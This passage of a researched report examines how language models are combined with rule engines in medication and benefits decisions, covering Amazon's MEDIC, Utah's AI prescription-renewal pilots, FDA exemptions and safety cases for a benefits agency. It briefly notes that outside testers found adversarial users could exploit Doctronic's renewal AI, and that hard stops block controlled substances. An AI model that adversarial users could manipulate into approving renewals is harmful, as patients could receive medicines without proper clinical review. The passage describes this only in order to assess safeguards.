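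1. Hundreds of rules expand abbreviations and tidy the text.
2. A small language model, DistilBERT, labels the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency.
3. Fixed pharmacy logic compares these parts with a drug catalogue, fills any gaps that the catalogue can answer, and assembles a sentence such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain".

DistilBERT doesn't write anything. It labels words that are already there, so it can mislabel a dose but can't make one up.

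MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of its safety checks fails:

- A part contradicts the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet.
- The model finds more than one value for the same part.
- There is a dose but no verb, and the drug requires one.
- There is no frequency.
- The drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

These checks stopped about 20% of cases. They are better at catching gaps and contradictions than at catching plausible mistakes. If a doctor wrote "daily" instead of "weekly" for methotrexate, MEDIC would pass the direction unless the catalogue listed a frequency for that drug.

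Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two models that wrote whole directions themselves, using 1,200 past prescriptions. They counted near misses, meaning suggestions so wrong that a pharmacist would have had to send them back. Claude 2.1, with ten examples in its prompt, made 4.38 times as many as MEDIC. One of its errors added a bedtime dose of insulin. T5, a smaller model trained on 1.5 million of the pharmacy's directions, made 1.51 times as many. Current models would probably do much better than either.

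MEDIC made fewer errors than T5 overall only because it declined the hard cases. Where MEDIC made a suggestion, T5 made 42% fewer errors. T5 was roughly six times as likely to make an error in the cases MEDIC declined as in the others, and its confidence scores didn't reflect the higher risk. Using T5 only for directions that passed MEDIC's checks would have produced fewer errors than either system alone, although MEDIC and T5 didn't differ significantly in clinically severe errors. The error count also excludes any mistakes technicians make when they type the declined cases unaided.

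The researchers also tested the first stage's rules alone, but scored the resulting directions only on how closely their wording matched the pharmacists'. A direction can score well even if it says "every 12 hours" instead of "every 4 hours".

Amazon then put MEDIC into its live system, and near misses fell by 33% (with a margin of error of 7 points either way). The system it replaced already combined rules with machine learning, so the result shows that MEDIC was a better combination but doesn't measure how much combining them helps. Other changes at the pharmacy may also have contributed, because the comparison was before-and-after. In live use, a near miss is an error that a pharmacist catches. If pharmacists trusted MEDIC's tidier directions and checked them less carefully, near misses would fall while more errors reached patients.

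There seems to have been no new trial since. An article from Stanford University (2025) about MEDIC restates the 2024 results.

### Models, rules and people on the same cases

A better test would give the same prescriptions to a rule engine, a model and a combination of the two, as Jurayj and colleagues did with tax cases. Recent studies of prescription checking have made other comparisons. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared five models with one another on 100 prescriptions from a question bank for a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The prescriptions contained 270 items to assess and had official answers, which made scoring easy, but they didn't test how the models handle the missing and contradictory records of a real clinic.

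*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covered 16 clinical specialties. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports that, in that study, a model and a human reviewer together detected significantly more medication errors than either alone. This suggests that the two miss different errors. But a detection rate doesn't include false alarms, which make clinicians ignore rule engines.

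The closest comparison for triage is the simulated medical helpline described earlier, where a model alone got 274 of 280 runs right and a rule-led design got 243. After the researchers fixed one fault in how a model judged callers' replies, the rule-led design got 278. Rules don't reliably improve on a model, and when they seem to make results worse, the cause may be the handoff between the model and the rules.

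None of these results shows how many patients each arrangement would harm. A useful trial would count missed errors by severity and false alarms per 100 prescriptions. It would also include cases where the right answer is to depart from the guideline, because without them a rule engine would look better than it is.

### Utah's automated renewals

In January 2026, Utah approved a 12-month pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles prescription renewals instead of only advising on them. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state argues that renewals make up about 80% of medication activity and that delays are a major cause of missed doses (Medical Economics, 2026).

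Fixed limits determine which requests Doctronic's system can consider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The system can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The company's list has about 190 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but excluding injectables.

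Within those limits, the AI asks the patient questions, checks for drug interactions, and either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician. This resembles letting a benefits system approve but never refuse, except that a wrong approval here could harm the patient, for example if her kidneys no longer clear the drug. Running out of medicine can also harm her, so neither mistake is always safer.

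Utah's trial of AI-driven prescription renewals reduces physicians' involvement in phases. In the first phase, which covers the first 250 patients according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a comment in JAMA Health Forum, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

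Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The table restates the article's percentages as counts per 100 requests.

| What the AI did | What the first physician thought | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 19 |
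| Escalated | Thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The figure rises to 97% if it includes renewals that only a second physician found appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had hesitated, so the extra review could raise the figure but not lower it. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and physicians who see a recommendation before deciding may defer to it. The state has started an independent review.

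Utah set a higher standard for its second pilot, run by the company Legion. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review Legion's first 250 decisions before any prescription goes out and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 99%. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet that standard. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck. It would have almost no chance of passing the second, but its mistakes in that stage would reach the pharmacy before physicians reviewed them.

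Legion's system must also escalate a case at once if it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. The list is fixed, but the software has to recognise each trigger. It can ask about pregnancy with a yes/no question, but noticing signs of mania in a patient's messages takes judgement, and the rule won't fire if the model misses them.

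About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. That is weak evidence about rare harms, since even 250 renewals without an incident would be consistent with a true rate of 1.2%. Outside testers found that adversarial users could exploit the system. The state replied that "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances, so a patient who fools the model still can't get an opioid. Those stops don't protect an honest patient who forgets to mention another drug. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI policy office examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which could reveal the omission.

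Doctors' groups have objected. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it began, and in April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October there were four such pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

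### When a clinician can check the reasoning

In the United States, software meant for diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. A 2016 law exempts some decision support. According to the FDA's guidance, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as notes, test results and guidelines.
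- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends showing the professional which inputs the software used, how its logic applied to the patient and which expected data were missing. The software doesn't have to be a rule engine, but one of the guidance's examples, an algorithm trained on 100,000 mammography cases, isn't exempt because doctors can't see what it took from the record or which variables mattered most. Software that suggests treatments for kidney failure can be exempt if it shows how the patient's details match published guidelines.

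A model that feeds an engine could probably qualify, but the engine's trace wouldn't be enough. Suppose a clinician writes that a patient's brother doesn't have asthma, and the model records that the patient doesn't. The engine then recommends a beta blocker that can be dangerous for people with asthma. The trace shows "asthma: no", and the doctor can't tell that this is wrong unless the software also shows her the sentence it came from. Source pointers and explicit "unknown" values would help a supplier meet the FDA's condition as well as catch errors. If the model classifies symptoms as "severe" or not, a pointer shows the evidence but not how the model weighed it.

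A model that reads a radiologist's written report can be exempt, but one that reads the scan itself can't. Software that warns of a stroke or sepsis can't be exempt either, because the clinician has too little time to check its reasoning. The guidance recognises that people over-rely on automated suggestions, but the condition is that a clinician is able to review the reasoning, which doesn't establish that a busy one will.

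Software that advises patients directly is never exempt. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the treatment plan, and fixed algorithms calculate each dose. According to Digital Health Insights, the language model doesn't decide whether to change a dose. But it could still affect the dose by recording a reading incorrectly. For example, a plan might add two units of insulin when the average of three morning readings is above 130. If a patient reports 124, 128 and 126, the average is 126 and the dose should stay the same. If the model records the last reading as 162, the average becomes 138 and the algorithms raise the dose.

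UpDoc has safety locks that prevent inappropriate increases when the patient reports new symptoms or the data don't fit the plan, but 162 is a plausible reading. The company did no clinical testing for the clearance, according to Innolitics, and relied on software, security and usability tests. It is unclear how much of the conversational AI the FDA reviewed. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* said the cleared version and the publicised AI agent might be different products. The consultancy later described the clearance as covering a language model, but in July an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

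Utah's renewals are hard to fit within the exemption, especially once physicians check only a sample, because no professional will then review the basis of most decisions. The FDA has nevertheless signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an FDA proposal from August to grade generative AI medical software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on adjusting insulin would rank high even if the software only gave information. Testers would evaluate the finished product instead of the underlying model, and would count sending everyone to the emergency department as a failure. The proposal isn't binding and doesn't change current policy.

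RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's concern that generative products may have too many possible inputs and outputs for traditional testing. In a combined system, this is less of a problem for the rule engine if the model passes it only a narrow record of facts. Testers can use traditional methods to check an insulin engine that accepts three readings and a current dose, and concentrate the newer methods on whether the model records what the patient said.

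## How can a safety case be built for the combined system?

A safety case brings together evidence about the parts of a system in one argument that the whole is safe enough to use. An agency needs that argument because it can test its payslip reader, prove parts of its rule engine correct and measure how well its officials review cases, and still not know whether the combined system is safe enough. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases widely. The method also suits a benefits system, because a failure could leave hundreds of families without money for food.

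### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the model reads weekly pay correctly in at least 99% of applications". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as the results of a test on 1,000 payslips. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, which here might be that the payslips were a random sample of last year's and that two clerks agreed on the right answers. The argument is often the weakest part, because an accurate test result may be a poor guide to how well the model will read next year's payslips.

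*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types. Some claims are that a system is safe outright, and others are that it is safe only under stated constraints. An argument can also be comparative, so an agency could argue that the new system wrongly refuses fewer families than its officials do now. That is easier to show than that the system meets an absolute limit, but it sets a low standard if officials often refuse families wrongly.

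In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. "Most applicants will soon send photographs instead of scans" is a defeater for the claim about weekly pay. The agency can test photographs, limit the claim to scans, or admit that some doubt remains. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which the team keeps revising the case as it assesses defeaters and new evidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage defeaters.

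### The top claim

A safety case starts with a description of the system and its setting. Suppose the agency that runs the food allowance decides 100,000 applications a year, 70,000 of them from families that qualify. A fixed version of a model fills the fact record, and software compares the record with payroll data. Doubtful cases go to officials, the engine decides the rest, and a template supplies the notice. The agency's top claim might be:

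> Over the next 12 months, for applications like those in the tests, no more than 1% of binding decisions will be wrong. The agency will wrongly refuse no more than 0.5% of qualifying families, both overall and within each listed group.

"Wrong" has to mean that the decision differs from what the law requires on the true facts. If it meant only that the decision didn't follow from the fact record, a misread payslip would never count as an error. The agency should also count an application left undecided after its deadline as a refusal, or it could meet the limit by not answering people.

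These limits would allow 1,000 wrong decisions a year, including 350 wrong refusals. Whether 350 is acceptable is a policy choice that no calculation can settle. One advantage of a safety case is that the agency has to write the number down.

The group limit is needed because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 2,000 of the qualifying families have handwritten payslips, and the agency wrongly refuses 200 of them, or one in ten. Those refusals add only 0.29 percentage points to the overall rate of wrong refusals. The groups should include people the system may treat differently for technical reasons, such as those with unusual payslips, and groups that the law protects from discrimination.

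### Five claims underneath it

The top claim is too broad to test in one go, so the agency divides it according to what could go wrong.

| Claim | Most decisions it may make wrong | Main evidence | A possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The facts are right | 0.4% | Tests on recent applications, comparison with payroll data | A large employer changes its payslips |
| Open terms are settled properly | 0.3% | A second official decides a sample of lodger cases without seeing the first answer | A tribunal rejects the agency's presumption about lodgers |
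| The rules match the law | 0.2% | Lawyers' review, generated test cases, comparison with a separately written version | A regulation that no test covers |
| The engine's result is the one delivered | 0.1% | Software matches every notice to the engine's log | A notice goes out from an old record |
| Errors can be found and reversed | Not counted | Audits, planted errors, appeal times | Families don't know they can appeal |

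If every wrong decision has at least one of the first four causes, the total can't be more than 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1%. This holds even if the causes tend to occur together. A file with both a misread wage and a wrongly classified lodger counts twice in the sum, so the true total would be lower. If the four causes were independent, the total would be 0.997%, so assuming independence would barely lower the limit. The agency can set limits for wrong refusals in the same way, for example by halving each figure in the table.

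Reversing errors limits how long wrong decisions last but doesn't prevent them, so the claim about reversal isn't part of the sum. The agency might claim, for example, that it corrects 80% of wrong refusals within 30 days. To support that, it needs to estimate how many wrong refusals there are, including those nobody complained about, so it has to audit a random sample of refusals.

The limit for rules needs special care because a coding mistake affects everyone in the same position. Suppose lawyers think there is a 10% chance that the engine's rule for seasonal workers is wrong, and seasonal workers make up 2% of applicants. The rule will produce either no wrong decisions or 2,000 of them, twice what the top claim allows for all causes together. The agency should record this as a 10% chance that the claim is false, not as an average error rate of 0.2%, which seems to meet the limit.

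### Why the engine is not a second check on the model

Suppose tests show that the model alone would misread 1.6% of applications badly enough to reverse the outcome. Someone might argue that this hardly matters because the rule engine behind it is simple and well tested, so a family gets a wrong decision only if both fail. A well-known result in safety engineering appears to support this argument.

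*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

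Multiplying the two channels' failure rates underestimates how often both fail when some demands are harder than others for both channels. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of those and on none of the rest. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But on a hard demand the chance that both fail is 10% × 10% = 1%, so both actually fail once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often.

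Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking a different question about the backup. Instead of how often it fails, they ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. If the backup is perfect, the reactor always shuts down when it should.
2. If the backup is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main channel does.
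3. On that assumption, the system fails only when the backup is imperfect and the main channel fails on the demand in question.
4. A fault in the backup's design is there or not there whatever the demand, so it doesn't affect the main channel's chance of failing on this one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

> chance of system failure ≤ chance that the main channel fails × chance that the backup is imperfect

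If one channel has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound on both failing together is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding another 1 in 100,000 for anything that could defeat both channels at once, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. The total is then about 2 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 1 in 100,000 for common causes, however good the evidence.

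If the same formula applied to the food allowance and the engine had a 1% chance of being imperfect, the model's misreadings would cause wrong decisions in 1.6% × 1% = 0.016% of applications, or 16 a year instead of 1,600.

The formula doesn't apply, because the engine gets all its facts from the model and so isn't a backup. If the model records 626 dollars instead of 620, even a perfect engine will refuse the family every time. In nuclear protection systems, by contrast, each channel often measures a different physical quantity, such as temperature or pressure. Here the fact record is, in Littlewood and Rushby's terms, a shared sensor. The allowance for common causes would have to be 1.6% instead of 1 in 100,000, and all 1,600 wrong decisions would remain.

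Even the 1% for the engine may be optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby reserve perfection for channels that are very simple or very carefully verified, and a national tax engine is neither simple nor easy to verify in full. They also define perfection by the harm to be avoided rather than by the specification, so software that correctly implemented Robodebt's income averaging would still have been imperfect.

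### What independent data restores

Payroll records give the agency something closer to a real second channel. A simple program can run the engine on both the payslip figures and the payroll figures, and refer the case to an official if the outcomes differ. If officials resolve these mismatches correctly, a misread payslip leads to a wrong decision only when the check misses it too.

The check can miss an error because its code is faulty or because the payroll data is missing or wrong. The code is short enough to be possibly perfect, so the formula applies to it. If the chance of a fault is 1%, the code contributes at most 0.016%. The payroll data is more accurate in some cases than in others, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that engineers should measure the reliability of such a signal instead of estimating its chance of being perfect.

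Suppose payroll data is missing or wrong for 5% of all applicants. The share is likely to be higher among applicants whose payslips the model misreads, because people who work for very small employers are more likely both to have odd payslips and to be missing from payroll records. Multiplying 1.6% by 5% to get 0.08% would therefore repeat the mistake of assuming independence. If the payroll data fails to reveal 24% of the model's misreadings, the contribution is 1.6% × 24% = 0.384%. Adding the 0.016% for faulty code brings the total to 0.4%, which just meets the limit for facts. The agency can measure the 24% only by checking cases the model got wrong and counting how many the payroll data would have missed.

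A second channel also has to be able to act without depending on the first. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their feed tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps was generating correct commands but could no longer send them. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the designers had programmed the warning system to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. An agency would make the same mistake if it consulted payroll data only when the model reported low confidence.

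In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the result to a "quasi-perfect" backup, whose failures are too rare to matter in practice. This claim is easier to support, but it still requires the backup to have its own source of facts.

### A refusal is not a safe default

Two-channel systems work best when there is a safe state to fall back on. Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily is expensive, but it doesn't release radiation, so designers can let either channel do it. The food allowance has no such safe state, because refusing, awarding and referring can each do harm.

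Suppose the payroll check disagrees with the payslip for 3% of qualifying families, mostly because the records are out of date. If the agency refused every family with a disagreement, it would wrongly refuse 2,100 a year, six times the limit, to catch other errors. Referring every family with a disagreement to an official is better, and paying them provisionally while they wait is the closest thing to a safe state. However, some of them will turn out not to qualify, and the agency may not get the money back.

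Littlewood and Rushby give an example of a safety mechanism that made matters worse. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and began to roll violently. Its monitoring software treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible, so it reported a fault in the data system and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The software worked as specified, but the high readings were real. An automatic rule that rejects a sharp fall in income as implausible could similarly harm someone who has just lost a job.

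### How much testing the numbers need

A test with no errors puts an upper limit on the error rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting all n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A perfect score on 300 cases therefore lets the agency say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. In general, zero errors in n cases gives an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

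For example, GPT-6's first tax program got all 51 returns for 2024 right. The exact upper limit on its error rate is 5.7%, so the program could still get more than one return in 20 wrong. That limit assumes the returns were a random sample of those the program would handle, but they were invented test cases.

| Claim | Limit | Cases needed with no errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions of any kind | 1% | 300 |
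| Wrong decisions caused by wrong facts | 0.4% | 750 |
| Wrong refusals | 0.5% | 600 qualifying families |
| Wrong refusals in each of ten groups | 0.5% | 600 qualifying families per group, 6,000 in total |
| A limit of 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

The group limits take by far the most work to test. If only 400 members of a group apply in a year, the agency can't gather 600 cases that year. It should say so in the safety case and let officials decide that group's applications until it has better evidence.

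A good system can also fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. The agency would do better to plan a larger test that allows a few errors. To support the 1% limit, it needs about 470 cases if the test allows one error and about 630 if it allows two.

Littlewood and Rushby say that random testing can provide strong evidence for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, provided that the test cases have the same mix as real use and the answers used for marking are right. Both conditions are difficult for a benefits agency to meet. Each test case also provides less evidence when errors cluster in similar documents. In Gurram's receipts, this clustering roughly halved the effective sample size.

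The claims beneath the top claim still need checking, even though 300 cases are enough to test the top claim directly. A rule that applies to one applicant in 500 has a better than even chance of not coming up in 300 random applications. Random testing works well for finding errors in reading documents, but errors in rules require proofs and test cases chosen to reach the rare branches.

Doubts about the claims add up, as the error rates do. If the agency is 95% confident in each of the first four claims, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. To guarantee 95% confidence in all four together, it needs 98.75% confidence in each, which increases the test of facts from 750 cases to about 1,100. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar rule for two-channel systems as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Some parts of a case, such as a lawyer's reading of a statute,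 are hard to express as a percentage. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) is part of continuing research on what such numbers mean and how to combine them.

### When the model or the rules change

A safety case describes one version of a system, so the agency has to repeat its tests before switching to a new model. It should also examine every case where the old and new versions lead to different outcomes. It needs fresh test cases too, because if it picks each new model by its score on the same 750 applications, it will eventually choose one that happens to suit those applications.

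A rule change can affect the safety case for the language model as well as the rule engine. When the allowance for each extra household member rises from 550 to 575 dollars, the limit for a family of three rises from 2,700 to 2,750 dollars. Different families are then close to the limit, and if more people earn around 2,750 than around 2,700, the same misreadings by the model will reverse more decisions. If the new rules also require a fact that the old ones didn't, such as childcare costs, the agency has no evidence yet that the model can read it. The agency also has to justify any claim that the engine is possibly perfect again for the new code.

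### Monitoring, appeals and suspension

Once the system is running, the agency can check whether the top claim is still true. Suppose officials re-examine 300 random decisions a month, starting from the original documents. If 1% of decisions are wrong, they should find about three errors. The agency could decide in advance to suspend the system if they find eight or more. At an error rate of 1%, that would happen by chance in about one month in 100. If the rate rose to 4%, the audit would trigger a suspension in about nine months out of ten. But a rise to 2% would trigger one in only about a quarter of months, so the agency should also look at totals over several months. Refusals need a larger sample of their own, because 300 random decisions will include very few wrong refusals.

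Appeals are useful evidence, but they give only a minimum count of wrong refusals and almost no information about wrong awards. Suppose the agency refuses 30,000 applications in a year, 600 families appeal and 240 of them win because the agency made a mistake. The top claim allows 350 wrong refusals, which leaves at most 110 among the 29,400 families that didn't appeal, or about 0.37%. To support that, officials would need to check about 800 of those refusals and find no errors. A low number of appeals isn't reassuring by itself, because the notices may be confusing or people may have given up.

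A single appeal can matter more than the totals. If a tribunal rules that the agency's presumption about lodgers is unlawful, the claim about open terms is false for everyone the presumption affected, and the agency can use its traces to find those people.

The safety case should set out what will happen in such situations before they arise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* does this for an AI coding agent, mapping the ways to start a shutdown and the actions that would follow. For the food allowance, the list might be:

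| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The model's version changes without approval | Stop automatic decisions that depend on its readings |
| The monthly audit finds eight or more errors | Officials take over all new decisions |
| One group exceeds its limit for wrong refusals | Officials decide that group's applications |
| Lawyers or a tribunal find a rule unlawful | Stop using the rule and reopen past cases |
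| A notice doesn't match the engine's log | Stop sending notices and correct those already sent |

Suspending the whole system isn't a safe state either, because more than 8,000 applications a month will then go to officials, and an agency that has cut most of its staff won't be able to process them. The safety case therefore needs evidence that this fallback works, such as results from a practice week without the system.

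### Existing standards

The National Health Service (NHS) in England already uses safety cases for software. The standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other organisations that use the product. Both require a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, to oversee a structured risk assessment. A manufacturer can write one case and reuse it, but each hospital has to write its own, because a product that is safe in one setting may be dangerous in another.

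This division would suit benefits too. A supplier could show how accurately its model reads common payslips, but only the agency knows how many of its applicants are near an income limit or send blurred photographs. An error in the NHS shows why the link between the two matters. Software mapped medical codes incorrectly to QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk. Like a correct rule engine given a wrong fact record, the calculator produced wrong scores for patients, and clinicians had to review seven years' worth of cases.

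According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions of the standards date from 2018 and do not adequately address AI. Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, argues that they assume that software behaves consistently, that testing reveals all the risks, and that real use matches the tests. A rule engine meets at least the first assumption, but a language model can break all three. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of a consultation on revising the standards. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* reports that in October the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, and that the medicines regulator opened a new phase of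 its AI testing programme, which will focus on monitoring products after release.

Many NHS organisations don't follow the existing standards. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Those that answered were using 14,747 digital products, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where organisations gave details, only 17.3% of products had the required documents for both standards, and 70.1% had them for neither. A missing document doesn't prove that a product is unsafe, but nobody was checking centrally. NHS bodies still only have to "have regard to" the standards, although newer laws will allow future versions to bind them and suppliers. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports on a follow-up study that recommends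 balancing central assessment of products with local risk management.

The best-developed method for the model itself is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues wrote for systems such as self-driving cars in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes it as a six-stage process with ready-made argument patterns. The stages cover the scope of the case, safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. An agency that rents a general-purpose language model can't complete the middle stages, because it didn't choose the training data or train the model. It has to rely more on testing the finished model and limiting what the model can do.

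AMLAS also covers only the machine-learning component. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, later guidance from the same group that covers the whole system in its environment. For the food allowance, AMLAS would help with the claim about facts, but the agency would still need a case covering the law, the officials and the notices.

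### Do safety cases make systems safer?

The most notorious safety case was for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety", with long documents, obscure language, outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. His review proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would not start by assuming that the system was safe.

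Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, adds that reviewers have the same bias, and recommends detailed regulations based on past accidents instead.

This could easily happen at the benefits agency. Suppose the system's true error rate is 1%, right at the limit. It has a 5% chance of getting through a 300-case test without an error. If the team responds to each failure by making a small change that has no effect and retesting on new cases, the chance of at least one perfect score in five attempts is 23%. The team honestly believes that it fixed the problem, and the safety case contains only the successful test.

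Some engineers doubt that the bias is so serious in practice. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another mailing-list post, by someone who works with professional assessors, reports no systematic difference between those who use safety cases and those who certify aircraft under other rules. Some companies even submit the same arguments to both groups. This is one person's impression, though, and a bias that everyone shared would be hard to notice. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes that claim, and offshore drilling would be dangerous under any system of regulation.

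Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms of them, such as the idea that engineers write the case only when the system is finished, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, they also admit that there has been very little research on whether safety cases work. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research suggesting that an unbiased case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce, and describes an experiment on whether the notation people use affects how they argue.

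Language models combined with rule engines don't yet have the long record of accidents that would make regulations based on past accidents a good alternative to a safety case. Robodebt and MiDAS do already justify a few fixed requirements, such as checking every rule against the statute. To make bias harder to act on, the agency can also register each test before running it, report all the results, including failures, and pay a separate team, with access to the documents and the traces, to find families that the system wrongly refused. The people who wrote the case will find it hard to see its gaps, so someone who doesn't answer to them should have the power to switch the system off.
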